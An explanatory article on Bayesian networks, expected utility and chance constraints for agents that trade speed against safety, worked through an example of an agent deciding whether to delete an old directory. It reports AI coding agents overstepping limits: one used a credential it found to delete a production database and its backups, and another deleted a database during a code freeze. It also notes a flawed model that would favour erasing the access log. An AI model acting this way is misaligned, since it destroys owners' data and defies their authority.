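# How agents weigh efficiency against safety in real time with Bayesian networks and probabilistic reasoning

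## The choice between acting fast and acting safely

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions to reach objectives, such as a ship's pilot or a program that tidies files on a server. Agents often have to choose between a quick course of action and a careful one before they know all the facts and while the situation is still changing. The standard approach combines a probabilistic model of the situation, often a Bayesian network (a graph of variables and the direct dependencies between them), with a rule for weighing what each action could gain against what it could destroy.

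Most of the theory is decades old, but it is now also applied to software agents built on language models, which write code, send messages and change live systems on a person's behalf. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, and notes that the field has no agreed definition. The wider sense above also includes vehicles and people.

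### Where efficiency and safety conflict

Efficiency here means how much of a task an agent completes for the time, money and human attention it uses. Safety means avoiding specified harms, especially irreversible ones. It is undefined until someone lists those harms. If the list includes only the loss of customer records, for example, an agent could wipe a researcher's notes and still count as safe.

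Acting fast and acting safely conflict because checks take time and some harms are permanent. If every mistake were easy to reverse, an agent could act first and repair the damage later, and checking beforehand would add little benefit.

In *The ETTO Principle*, the industrial-safety researcher Erik Hollnagel named a closely related conflict the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. People at work usually give up some thoroughness for efficiency. Hollnagel regards this as normal, because the same adjustments that usually make work go right occasionally lead to an accident. In a passage reproduced on the reading-notes site mamund (2014), he contrasts the time and effort people spend preparing an activity with what they spend doing it. He concludes that nobody can maximise both, and that an activity without a minimum of each cannot be expected to succeed. Thoroughness is only a means to safety,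 though, and a long check that looks for the wrong thing takes as much time as a good one without preventing an accident.

In a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions by agents running on its models), Anthropic found that 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The sample covers only one company's traffic, and Claude itself classified the calls. Because each call was assessed in isolation, the count could miss a series of steps that look harmless individually but together cause a permanent loss. Even so, the figure suggests that an agent which checks every action equally hard does nearly all of its checking on actions where little is at stake.

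Safety checks also take human attention, which people ration. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, newcomers let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved much of their checking from before the action to during it, which works well for slow, reversible jobs but badly for fast, destructive ones.

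### Where they do not conflict

In late April 2026 a programming agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, in nine seconds. The same command wiped the backups, and a 30-hour outage followed, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, which relied on the founder's account. The agent had been working on a routine task in a practice environment when a credential failed to match. It looked for its own fix instead of stopping to ask, according to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026). The loss may not have been permanent, since ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reported that the cloud provider's chief executive helped to restore data.

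In this case, the careful choice was also the faster one. Suppose asking the owner takes five minutes and always prevents the mistake. A thirty-hour outage lasts 360 times as long, so even ignoring safety, asking saves time on average if more than one action in 360 would otherwise cause such an outage. An agent correcting spelling in text files is far below that rate, so asking before each edit would waste time. An agent about to run a destructive command with a credential it has just found in an unrelated file is very probably above it. Speed and safety conflict in the cases between these, where checking takes more time than it saves on average and the harm it prevents is rare but severe.

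Some accidents involve no trade-off between speed and safety. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from Replit, a software-development platform, deleted a live company database during a "code and action freeze", when nobody was supposed to change production systems. The customer, Jason Lemkin, said the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Because the freeze already prohibited the change, it is not clear that better probability estimates would have helped. Probabilistic reasoning is meant for cases where the agent is allowed to act but the facts are uncertain.

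### Degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

In the Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident an agent is that a claim is true. An agent's degrees of belief must be consistent with one another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates why with a bet. Suppose an agent has a degree of belief of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, which add up to 1.05 rather than 1. It would pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent spends $105 to get $100 back whether or not the claim is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. One objection is that a confident person may still refuse to bet because they dislike betting. That objection has less force against a machine that computes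 its choices directly from its probabilities, since any inconsistency in the probabilities carries over into its choices.

The probability before a piece of evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule, which goes back to an essay by the British cleric Thomas Bayes that appeared after his death, connects them. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ [P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not H) × P(E given not H)]

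The top line is the probability that H is true and the evidence appears. The bottom line is the probability that the evidence appears, whether or not H is true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) uses American mortality figures as an example. About 0.87% of the Americans alive on 1 January 2000 died during that year. About 57% of those who died were 75 or older, compared with 5.6% of those who survived. In a group of 10,000, then, about 50 of the 87 people who died and 555 of the 9,913 who survived were 75 or older. If someone picks an American at random and learns only that the person was in this age group, the probability that the person died that year rises from under 1% to 50 in 605, or about 8%.

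The evidence in this example was ten times as likely if the person died as if the person lived, but the posterior probability of death is still only 8% because the prior was so low. An agent that treats a strong warning sign as near-certainty overlooks the prior and will stop for far too many false alarms. When the possible harm is large, though, it is a worse mistake to ignore the sign because the danger is "still unlikely".

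Bayes' rule does not supply the prior. For mortality, anyone can estimate it by counting deaths. For an unfamiliar directory on a server, an agent's designer might use the share of old directories that owners later wanted back, but without such records the designer has to make a judgement. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians also require, roughly, that belief be spread evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason to do otherwise. Applied naively to "someone needs this directory" and "nobody does", that rule would give a 50% chance that someone needs it, which most system administrators would find absurd for a directory nobody has mentioned in years.

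### Expected utility

To choose an action, an agent needs both probabilities and utilities, which are numbers that measure how good or bad each outcome is. The expected utility of an action is the average of its outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability. The standard advice is to choose the action with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 in any weather, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

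If the utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead, the order of the outcomes would stay the same, but taking the umbrella would be worth 4 and leaving it 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the better choice would be to leave it. The agent therefore needs to know how much worse one outcome is than another, not just which is worse. The choice of units makes no difference, because doubling every utility, or adding 7 to each, never changes which action is best.

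One argument for maximising expected utility is that it gives good results in the long run. Another comes from a family of theorems showing that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions of rationality already maximises expected utility, whether or not they compute it. The long-run argument looks weakest where safety matters most, because an agent that destroys the only copy of something cannot make up the loss in later decisions. Expected utility is still the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion and imprecise probabilities among the main challenges to it. Some designers also add a hard limit on the probability of the worst harms.

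### What real time adds

Unlike the walker at the door, an agent acting in real time has limited time to decide, and the facts may change while it deliberates. For example, a directory that looks abandoned at noon may be in use by 12:05 because a scheduled job has started writing to it. The agent can also lose options while it waits, because the disk fills up or the owner who could have answered a question goes home.

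An agent should account for the time it spends reasoning, because a rough answer can be more useful than an exact one that arrives too late to act on. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) discusses this as real-time rationality. The agent weighs the benefit of more computation against the loss from acting on a partial result, using what it knows about how quickly its reasoning method improves an answer.

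Hollnagel thought that people make such trade-offs by rule of thumb, while machines make them only if a designer builds them in, and then by following an algorithm (cited in mamund, 2014). Language-model agents fit this division poorly. As far as the published accounts show, nobody wrote a rule telling the PocketOS agent to look for a credential, so the behaviour presumably came from training. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, but a trained tendency to ask has no stated threshold. Writing down the probabilities and the stakes produces a threshold that a person can inspect and dispute.

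### The running example

A software agent tasked with freeing disk space finds an old directory. It can delete the directory immediately, archive it first, or ask the owner. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| What the agent is unsure of | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone still needs the directory (the prior) | 5% |
| The access log shows recent reads, if someone needs it | 80% |
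| The access log shows recent reads, if nobody needs it | 10% |
| A backup works, whether or not anyone needs the directory | 90% |

Freeing the space earns 10 points. Archiving loses 3 points for delay and another 25 if someone needs the directory, because it must then be restored, but no data is permanently lost. Asking loses 4 points for delay and always gets a true answer, after which the agent deletes the directory or leaves it alone. Deleting immediately involves no delay, but if someone needs the directory, it loses 50 points if the backup works and 1,000 if it doesn't.

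| Action | Nobody needs it | Someone needs it, backup works | Someone needs it, backup fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 10 | 10 − 50 = −40 | 10 − 1,000 = −990 |
| Archive first | 10 − 3 = 7 | 7 − 25 = −18 | 7 − 25 = −18 |
| Ask the owner | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0 − 4 = −4 | 0 − 4 = −4 |

Let p be the probability that someone needs the directory. The agent's choice doesn't affect whether anyone needs it, so p is the same for every action.

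- **Delete now.** The agent gains 10 for certain. With probability p it also suffers a loss, which averages 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 45 + 100 = 145. The expected utility is 10 − 145p.
- **Archive first.** The agent gets 7 for certain and loses 25 with probability p, so the expected utility is 7 − 25p.
- **Ask the owner.** The agent pays 4 for certain and gains 10 only if nobody needs the directory, which has probability 1 − p. That gives 10(1 − p) − 4 = 6 − 10p.

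The access log affects these formulas only through p, which the agent can revise by Bayes' rule after reading the log.

The first number in each formula is what the action yields when there is nothing to worry about, and it is highest for deletion. The number in front of p is how much the action loses if it turns out to be wrong, and deletion loses almost six times as much as archiving. At the prior of 5%, deletion comes to 2.75, archiving to 5.75 and asking to 5.5, so deleting at once is the worst of the three choices even though it would be harmless 95 times in 100.

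That result depends mostly on the value of 1,000 the designer gave to permanent loss. The one case in ten where the backup fails contributes 100 of the average loss of 145. If the designer had set the permanent loss at 100, it would still be the worst outcome in the table, but deletion would come to 7.25 and beat both alternatives.

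## How a Bayesian network represents what the agent believes

Bayes' rule links one hypothesis to one piece of evidence, but an agent on a server is unsure of many related facts at once, such as who owns a directory and whether last night's backup finished. To answer any question about these facts, the agent needs their joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of them. Twenty yes-or-no facts have 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. No administrator could estimate that many probabilities, and hardly any server has enough history to get them by counting. A Bayesian network expresses the same distribution with far fewer numbers because it includes only the dependencies that exist.

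### Variables, arrows and tables

The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out much of the theory in the 1980s. Pearl and Russell (2010) acknowledge in *Bayesian Networks* that the geneticist Sewall Wright had begun the tradition of basing probability models on graphs long before. Pearl (2011) gives a small example in *Bayesian Networks*, an encyclopedia entry he wrote in 1997. The season influences whether it rains and whether a lawn sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler can each wet the pavement, and a wet pavement may be slippery.

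Each of these five things is a variable. An arrow from rain to wet pavement means that the wetness depends directly on the rain, which makes rain a parent of wet pavement. No arrow runs from season to slipperiness, because the season affects slipperiness only through the other variables. As *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) explains, the arrows must not form a loop, so following them never leads back to the starting variable.

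Every variable also has a conditional probability table, which lists the probability of each of the variable's values for every combination of its parents' values. The table for wet pavement has four rows, one for each combination of rain or no rain with sprinkler on or off. The table for a variable without parents contains only its prior probabilities.

The joint distribution is the product of these tables:

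P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ given its parents) × … × P(xₙ given its parents)

For the pavement, that means P(season) × P(rain given season) × P(sprinkler given season) × P(wet given rain and sprinkler) × P(slippery given wet).

Any joint distribution can be written as a product of factors, each giving the probability of one variable conditional on all the variables before it in some order. The network drops from each factor the earlier variables that make no difference once the parents' values are fixed. Pearl (1986) showed in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* that the resulting tables, which give each variable's probabilities conditional on its parents, are always consistent and determine a complete distribution. Other ways of specifying a distribution carry more risk of inconsistency. For example, if a designer states separate joint probabilities for each pair among three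 variables, the numbers will normally contradict each other.

A yes-or-no variable needs one number per row of its table, since the probability of "no" is whatever remains. With at most three parents, it has at most eight rows, so 20 such variables need fewer than 160 numbers instead of about a million. *Inference in Graded Bayesian Networks* (2019) describes a network of 24 yes-or-no variables that needs only 95 numbers, compared with 16,777,216 entries in the full table, partly because 15 of the variables have no parents. The saving disappears if everything depends on everything else, because a single variable with 19 parents would need 524,288 numbers.

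### Reading independence from the graph

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the agent knows the third, learning one does not change the probability of the other. For example, if the agent already knows that the pavement is wet, learning that it rained does not change the probability that the pavement is slippery. Pearl gave a rule for finding such independencies from the arrows alone, based on how two arrows meet at the variable between them.

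| How the arrows meet | Example | Path if the middle variable is unknown | Path if the middle variable is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | rain → wet pavement → slippery | open | blocked |
| Fork | rain ← season → sprinkler | open | blocked |
| Collider | rain → wet pavement ← sprinkler | blocked | open |

If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent given what the agent knows, so evidence about one doesn't change its belief about the other. Pearl called this d-separation. A collider also opens when the agent learns about something downstream of it. For example, rain and the sprinkler become dependent when the agent hears that a passer-by slipped, even if nobody has looked at the pavement.

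Any independence found with the rule holds whatever numbers are in the tables. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, a paper that first appeared in 1989, also turned the rule into an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the number of arrows. An agent can therefore quickly find which variables and tables cannot affect the answer to its question, and ignore them before starting the arithmetic, which may take far longer.

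### The directory as a network

The running example begins with three variables: whether someone needs the directory, whether the access log shows recent reads, and whether the backup works. An arrow runs from need to reads, because people who need a directory tend to open its files. The backup has no arrows, since it works 90% of the time whether or not anyone needs the directory. Four numbers fill all the tables (5%, 80%, 10% and 90%). The backup affects how much harm a mistaken deletion would do, but the agent can ignore it when working out whether anyone needs the directory.

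The update is easy to do by hand with 10,000 directories of this kind. Someone needs 500 of them, and 400 of those show recent reads. Nobody needs the other 9,500, but 950 of those also show recent reads.

- **The log shows reads.** There are 400 + 950 = 1,350 such directories, and someone needs 400 of them. The probability rises from 5% to 400 ÷ 1,350 = 29.6%.
- **The log shows no reads.** There are 100 + 8,550 = 8,650 such directories, and someone needs 100 of them. The probability falls from 5% to 100 ÷ 8,650 = 1.16%.

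Reads in the log make it about six times as likely that someone needs the directory, but the odds are still better than two to one that nobody does. A log with no reads makes it less likely that anyone needs the directory, but an owner would still miss about one such directory in 87.

### Explaining away

Something must be reading the 950 directories that nobody needs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a virus scanner, which opens every file it checks, has run on the directory. The scan becomes a fourth variable with its own arrow to "reads", and the table for "reads" now has four rows.

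| | Probability of reads if a scan ran | Probability of reads if no scan ran |
|---|---|---|
| Someone needs the directory | 98% | 78% |
| Nobody needs it | 90% | 1.11% |

These figures, averaged over the chance of a scan, give the same 80% and 10% as before: 0.1 × 98% + 0.9 × 78% = 80%, and 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 1.11% = 10%. An agent that knows nothing about scans would still arrive at 29.6% after seeing reads.

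A scan has run on 1,000 of the 10,000 directories. Someone needs 50 of these, and 49 of those 50 show reads. Nobody needs the other 950, but 855 of them show reads. If the agent sees reads and then learns that a scan ran, the probability that someone needs the directory drops from 29.6% to 49 ÷ 904, or about 5.4%, which is almost back to the prior, because the scan explains the reads. If the agent learns instead that no scan ran, the probability rises to 78.7%, because hardly anything else reads an abandoned directory.

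This pattern is called explaining away. *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* (Kim and Pearl, 1983) gives an early description of it. Mr. Holmes hears from a neighbour that his burglar alarm is ringing. On the drive home, he hears a radio report of an earthquake, which could also have set off the alarm, so he has less reason to suspect a burglar. Without the neighbour's call, the earthquake report would not have changed how likely he thought a burglary was. Similarly, the scanner's schedule is useless to the agent until the agent has looked at the access log.

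People tend to explain away too little. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 language models with 48 university students on 11 questions about two independent causes of one effect. It measured explaining away as the gap between how probable one cause seemed when the other was absent and when it was present, given that the effect had occurred. For the directory, this gap is 78.7% − 5.4%, or about 73 percentage points. The students' gap was only about 10 points, and most of the models had a much larger one. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) had earlier found explaining away in 27 of 30 models. The test stories gave no base rates, so the gap had no correct size, and a larger one is not necessarily better.

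Two other results from the 2026 comparison matter more for an agent that reads logs. Irrelevant text in the question weakened explaining away in many models, though instructions to reason step by step largely restored it. Most models also gave less weight than people did to causes the story had not mentioned. For the directory, that would mean replacing the 1.11% with zero. An agent that saw reads and knew no scan had run would then be certain that someone needs the directory, even though a colleague's search tool might have opened the files.

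### Where the graph and the numbers come from

When an expert builds the network, they take each variable in turn, name the direct influences on it, and estimate its probability table. Pearl pointed out that the independencies in the graph hold even if the expert is careless with the numbers. It helps if the arrows run from causes to effects. Kim and Pearl held that people find it easier to judge how often a cause produces an effect than how often the effect is due to that cause.

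The cause-to-effect numbers are also easier to reuse in other settings. On a server where someone needs 20% of the old directories, the 80% and 10% for reads could stay the same, and Bayes' rule would give a posterior of 67% after reads. An expert who had written down "29.6% if the log shows reads" would have to make a new estimate.

Large tables are hard for experts to fill in. A common shortcut is the noisy-OR, which assumes that each cause can produce the effect on its own and that the causes fail to do so independently of one another. It needs one strength for each cause plus a "leak" for causes outside the model, so ten causes require 11 numbers instead of 1,024. In the scan table, the three entries other than 98% would determine a noisy-OR, which would give 97.8% for the fourth.

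Given a graph and good records, the agent's designer can fill in the tables by counting, but some combinations are rare. Among 200 old directories, only about one would be both needed and recently scanned, which is too few to estimate the 98%. Data can also help find the graph itself, through statistical tests of which variables are independent or a search for the graph that best fits the data.

In practice, designers often combine the two. *Survey of Bayesian Network Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles (IAVs)* (Díaz de León Torres, Molina and Campoy, 2019) notes that experts can find it hard to explain what they know and that eliciting it takes time, so researchers use data to build or improve the structure. The survey also recommends checking the result, for instance by varying each number over a plausible range to see how much the output changes. In the three-variable network,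 the 10% rate of reads in unneeded directories is worth estimating carefully, because changing it to 5% would raise the posterior after reads from 29.6% to 45.7%, and changing it to 20% would lower it to 17.4%.

Language models are a newer source of both graphs and numbers. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) compares graphs from a language model alone, from 100 data samples, and from both together. Errors are the arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse to get the true graph. On Hailfinder, a weather-forecasting network, the model alone averaged 76.8 errors, a standard search through the data 72.0, and the combination 63.8. The model alone made more errors than the data search on a network about COVID (45.0 against 32.6), but about half as many on another network (15.6 against 30.8). Hailfinder is a well-known test case, so the model may have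 seen it in training, an advantage an agent would not have in an unfamiliar company's systems.

*ANCHOR* (2026) goes further by getting the conditional probabilities directly from a language model. It then assumes that the two competing hypotheses start out equally likely, which would be absurd for an old directory. With a prior of 50% instead of 5%, recent reads in the log would give a posterior of 89%.

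### Seeing and doing

Observational data alone often cannot settle which way an arrow should point. The directory network predicts just as well if the arrow runs backwards, from reads to need. In the reversed network's tables, 13.5% of directories show reads, and someone needs 29.6% of those and 1.16% of the rest. The product of these tables is the same joint distribution as before, so both networks give the same answer to every question about what the agent might observe.

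Reversing arrows usually makes a network more complicated, so *p-d-Separation* (2020) associates the causal network with the simplest one. Pearl imagined a detector that goes off if any of several coins lands heads. With 20 coins, the causal graph has 20 arrows, one from each coin to the detector. If the detector comes first in the order of variables, the graph needs 210 arrows, one from each variable to every later one. A more complicated network can still predict well, which may be enough for an agent that only watches.

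An agent that acts must also distinguish observing a variable from setting it. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 1994) compares reading a barometer with moving its needle by hand. A low reading is a sign of a storm, but not if someone has pushed the needle down. Ordinary conditioning treats the two cases alike, so Pearl wrote P(y given do(x)) for the probability of y when someone forces x to take a value. To calculate it in a causal network, the agent fixes x, deletes the arrows into it, and removes x's conditional probability table from the product that gives the joint distribution. Someone who sees a sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry, unless they have just switched it on themselves.

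Suppose the cleanup agent considers clearing the access log before it decides. In the causal network, this cuts the arrows into the reads node and correctly leaves the probability of need at 5%. In the backwards network, an empty log lowers that probability to 1.16%, and the expected utility of deletion appears to rise from 2.75 to 8.32. An agent using the backwards network would therefore conclude that destroying the evidence makes deletion safer. If the agent instead copied the directory to an archive, the log would show recent reads, and an agent that forgot it had caused them would raise its estimate of the probability of need to 29.6%.

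*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes how this mistake can arise in a model that learns from experts. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. The model sees only records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. If the model then picks a box at random and treats that choice as if the expert had made it, it becomes certain of winning, although the true probability is one half. The model gets the correct probability if it treats its choice as an intervention.

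Something similar could happen with deletions. Suppose administrators who knew the facts deleted 90% of the unneeded directories and 1% of the needed ones. In their records, only about 0.06% of the deleted directories were needed. An agent trained on those records, which doesn't know what the administrators knew, might treat its own decision to delete as evidence that deletion is safe. The probability that someone needs the directory would still be 5%.

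As Ortega and colleagues point out, conventional controllers avoid this problem because their designers keep the agent's actions outside the probability model. The problem also shrinks when the agent can see whatever guided the expert, since conditioning and intervening then give the same result. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues that a little further training on the correct behaviour removes the delusion, so a model can learn from records first and correct the error afterwards. This requires training situations in which the agent lacks the expert's knowledge and the consequences reveal that lack.

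### What the graph cannot show

An arrow shows that one variable may depend directly on another, but not how strongly or under what conditions. When no scan has run, reads are about 70 times as likely if someone needs the directory. When one has run, they are barely more likely (98% if someone needs it, 90% if not). The arrow from need to reads is the same in both cases, and only the table shows that the log provides almost no evidence of need after a scan.

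Two variables can also be independent despite an open path between them, if the numbers happen to cancel out. A new employee might make reads more likely by using old files and less likely by moving projects elsewhere, with no overall effect. Geiger and colleagues state that the graph shows every independence that holds whatever the numbers are, so finding a coincidental one like this requires examining the tables.

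A missing arrow between two variables means that neither is assumed to depend directly on the other, but the diagram doesn't show whether anyone checked that assumption. For example, the three-variable network looked complete until the virus scan came up.

A Bayesian network cannot represent feedback within a single time step because its arrows cannot form a loop. For example, a full disk can make a scheduled job fail, and the failed job can write error messages that fill the disk further. An arrow from disk to job and another from job to disk would form a loop. The usual solution is to give each variable a copy for every time step, so that the disk at noon affects the job at noon, which affects the disk at 12:05.

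## Three rules for turning probabilities into a choice

A Bayesian network gives an agent probabilities, but it doesn't include the actions the agent can take or the value of their outcomes. A decision network, also called an influence diagram, adds both. The decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson were among those who developed it in the 1970s. The agent still needs a rule for choosing, and three common rules can lead to three different choices about the same directory.

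### From a Bayesian network to a decision network

In *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, Shachter draws uncertain variables as ovals, decisions as rectangles and values as rounded rectangles. An arrow into an uncertain variable still stands for a dependence. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent will know that variable before it chooses. An arrow from a variable into a value node, also called a utility node, means the variable affects the score.

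The directory's decision network keeps the three earlier variables (need, reads and backup) and the arrow from need to reads. It adds a decision with three options (delete, archive, ask) and a utility node that holds the scores. An arrow runs from reads to the decision because the agent checks the log before choosing. Arrows also run from the decision, need and backup to the utility node. Reads has no arrow to the utility node because it doesn't affect the score directly and matters only as evidence about need. No arrow runs from the decision to need because the choice doesn't affect whether the directory is needed.

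Howard and Matheson's original method converted an influence diagram into a decision tree with a branch for every combination of choices and events, so the tree grew exponentially with the number of variables. *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (Shachter, 1986) introduced an algorithm that operates directly on the diagram, removing one node at a time until only a utility remains. For the directory, the algorithm works as follows.

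1. Average out the backup. The agent can't observe it and only the utility depends on it, so a mistaken deletion gets the single value −135, which is 10 minus the average loss of 145.
2. Reverse the arrow between need and reads with Bayes' rule, since the agent will know the log and not the need when it chooses. Then average out need, using 29.6% after reads and 1.16% after no reads. The table below shows the result.
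3. In each row of the table, pick the action with the highest number.
4. Average the two winning numbers over what the log may show: 0.865 × 8.32 + 0.135 × 3.04 = 7.61. This is what the whole situation is worth before the agent opens the log.

| What the log shows | Delete now | Archive first | Ask the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recent reads (86.5% of directories) | 8.32 | 6.71 | 5.88 |
| Recent reads (13.5%) | −32.96 | −0.41 | 3.04 |

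The solution is a policy, which specifies a choice for every observation the agent might make. In this case, the agent chooses to delete if the log contains no reads and to ask if it contains any. Reversing the arrow is harmless here because none of the three actions affects the log before the agent reads it.

When there are several decisions in a row, the algorithm starts from the last one and works backwards. The decisions must have an order in time, and at each one the agent must remember everything it saw and did earlier. Shachter calls the second requirement "no forgetting". A software agent that drops old log entries from its working memory violates it, and the policy may then depend on information the agent no longer has. Designers can also use their existing software for ordinary Bayesian networks, since *A method for using belief networks as influence diagrams* shows how to translate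 one kind of diagram into the other.

Drawing the diagram can expose costly mistakes. Shachter recalls a model of contract bidding that experts accepted for many years. The model assumed that, once a company knows its own bid, its competitors' bids give no further information about what the contract is worth. This assumption was buried in the mathematics, but in the diagram it appears as a single missing connection. It is wrong because a company that wins an auction has usually bid more than everyone else thought sensible, so winning is itself a sign of having overestimated. Analysts noticed the error only in 1971, after it had led oil companies to overpay by many millions of dollars for leases in the Gulf of Mexico.

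A network may have more than one utility node, and Shachter assumes that the total value is their sum. The directory's scores could come from two nodes, one for efficiency (the space gained, minus the delay) and one for harm (the losses if someone needs the directory). Adding them assumes that a lost directory and a few minutes' delay can be measured on the same scale. The rules below differ on whether an agent should make that assumption.

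### Expected utility puts a price on harm

The standard rule accepts the common scale and maximises expected utility, which for an action a is

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome given a and the evidence) × U(outcome).

When only one probability matters, the rule reduces to comparing that probability with a few fixed numbers. Suppose a fast action is better than a careful one by G points if all is well, and worse by H points if it isn't. The agent should act fast if

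p < G ÷ (G + H).

If nobody needs the directory, deleting beats archiving by 10 − 7 = 3 points. If someone does, deleting is worse by 135 − 18 = 117. The threshold between them is 3 ÷ (3 + 117), or 2.5%. Archiving beats asking by 1 point if nobody needs the directory and is worse by 14 if someone does, so that threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 14), or about 6.7%. The agent should delete when p is below 2.5%, archive when it is between 2.5% and 6.7%, and ask when it is higher.

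A designer can work out these thresholds in advance, so that an agent short on time only has to check which band p falls in. If the log shows reads, p is 29.6%, which is far enough inside the asking band that moderate errors in the tables wouldn't move it out. If the agent then learns that a virus scan explains the reads, p falls to 5.4% and the agent should archive.

The best-known argument for putting everything on one scale comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They showed that an agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of a single utility function if its preferences between gambles meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two gambles, and its preferences are never circular. If it prefers one gamble to another, it still does after the same third gamble is mixed into both in equal proportion (independence). If it ranks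 three outcomes as good, middling and bad, some gamble between the good and the bad one is exactly as attractive to it as getting the middling one for certain (continuity).

Continuity also suggests a way to measure how bad an outcome is. In the running example, a deletion that the agent has to undo from the backup scores −40. A gamble with a 5% chance of permanent loss and a 95% chance of a clean deletion has the same expected score, since 0.05 × (−990) + 0.95 × 10 = −40. A designer who sets the penalty for permanent loss at 1,000 is therefore claiming that the owner would find the two equally bad. If the owner would much rather restore the backup, the penalty is too low.

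The usual objection is that nobody can answer such questions reliably, because the person who assigns a value to the data often isn't the one who would lose it, and the agent may not know what the directory contains. Some owners will also say that no odds justify gambling with irreplaceable research data, which amounts to rejecting continuity. That position is hard to live by, since the same owners keep working on disks that sometimes fail and don't back up their work after every sentence.

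The penalty for permanent loss only has to be roughly right. Before the agent opens the log, archiving is better than deleting as long as the penalty is above 400 points. After a log with no reads, deleting is better as long as the penalty is below 2,395. After a log with reads, asking is best whatever the penalty. A designer who is sure only that the penalty lies between 400 and 2,395 can therefore settle all three cases. If the plausible range is 500 to 50,000, the choice after a log with no reads stays open, and it is worth talking to the owner before the agent is deployed.

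### A chance constraint caps harm

Many engineers prefer to take the gravest harm out of the sum and limit its probability instead. The agent then solves

maximise EU(a), subject to P(harm given a and the evidence) ≤ Δ,

where Δ is the highest probability of harm that the designer will accept. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, a method for planning under a failure limit, defend this approach on practical grounds. With a single reward, designers have to tune the penalty for failure until the agent behaves acceptably. A maximum failure probability is easier for people to state, and it is often the form that requirements already take in aviation and finance.

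Suppose the designer caps the risk of permanent loss at 0.1%. If the log shows no reads, there is a 1.16% chance that someone needs the directory. The backup fails one time in ten, so deletion carries a 0.116% risk of permanent loss, which is above the cap, and the agent can't delete. Neither archiving nor asking risks permanent loss, and archiving has the higher expected utility, so the agent archives.

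A cap also protects against a distorted sense of urgency. If an impatient operator convinces the agent that delays are ten times as harmful as they are, archiving loses 30 points for delay and asking loses 40. At the prior of 5%, deleting still has an expected utility of 2.75, while archiving drops to −21.25 and asking to −30.5. An agent that maximises expected utility would then delete the directory, despite a 0.5% chance of losing it for good. Under the cap, it would archive the directory however urgent the job seemed.

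A cap may not avoid the problem of choosing a penalty for permanent loss. At p = 1.16%, an agent that maximises expected utility would archive only if that penalty were at least 2,395 points. The capped agent also archives, so it acts as if the penalty were at least that high, even though its designer set it at 1,000. This implied minimum falls as p rises, from 2,800 just above 1%, where the cap starts to exclude deletion, to 1,300 at 2%. Below 1% the cap has no effect. An owner who valued the data consistently would not behave this way.

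Caps seem to suit committees, whose members may agree on a probability even if they would never agree on a price. But somebody still has to choose the number, and Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) point out in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* that there is little guidance on what level to set. With two kinds of harm, the designer must also decide whether to cap the probability of each separately or the probability that either occurs.

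A small difference in the backup's failure rate can change the choice. In the running example, the cap rules out deletion at a failure rate of 10% but would allow it at 8.6%. A thousand test restores would leave a typical error of about one percentage point, so the two rates would be hard to distinguish. Without the cap, the agent would choose deletion at any failure rate below about 25%.

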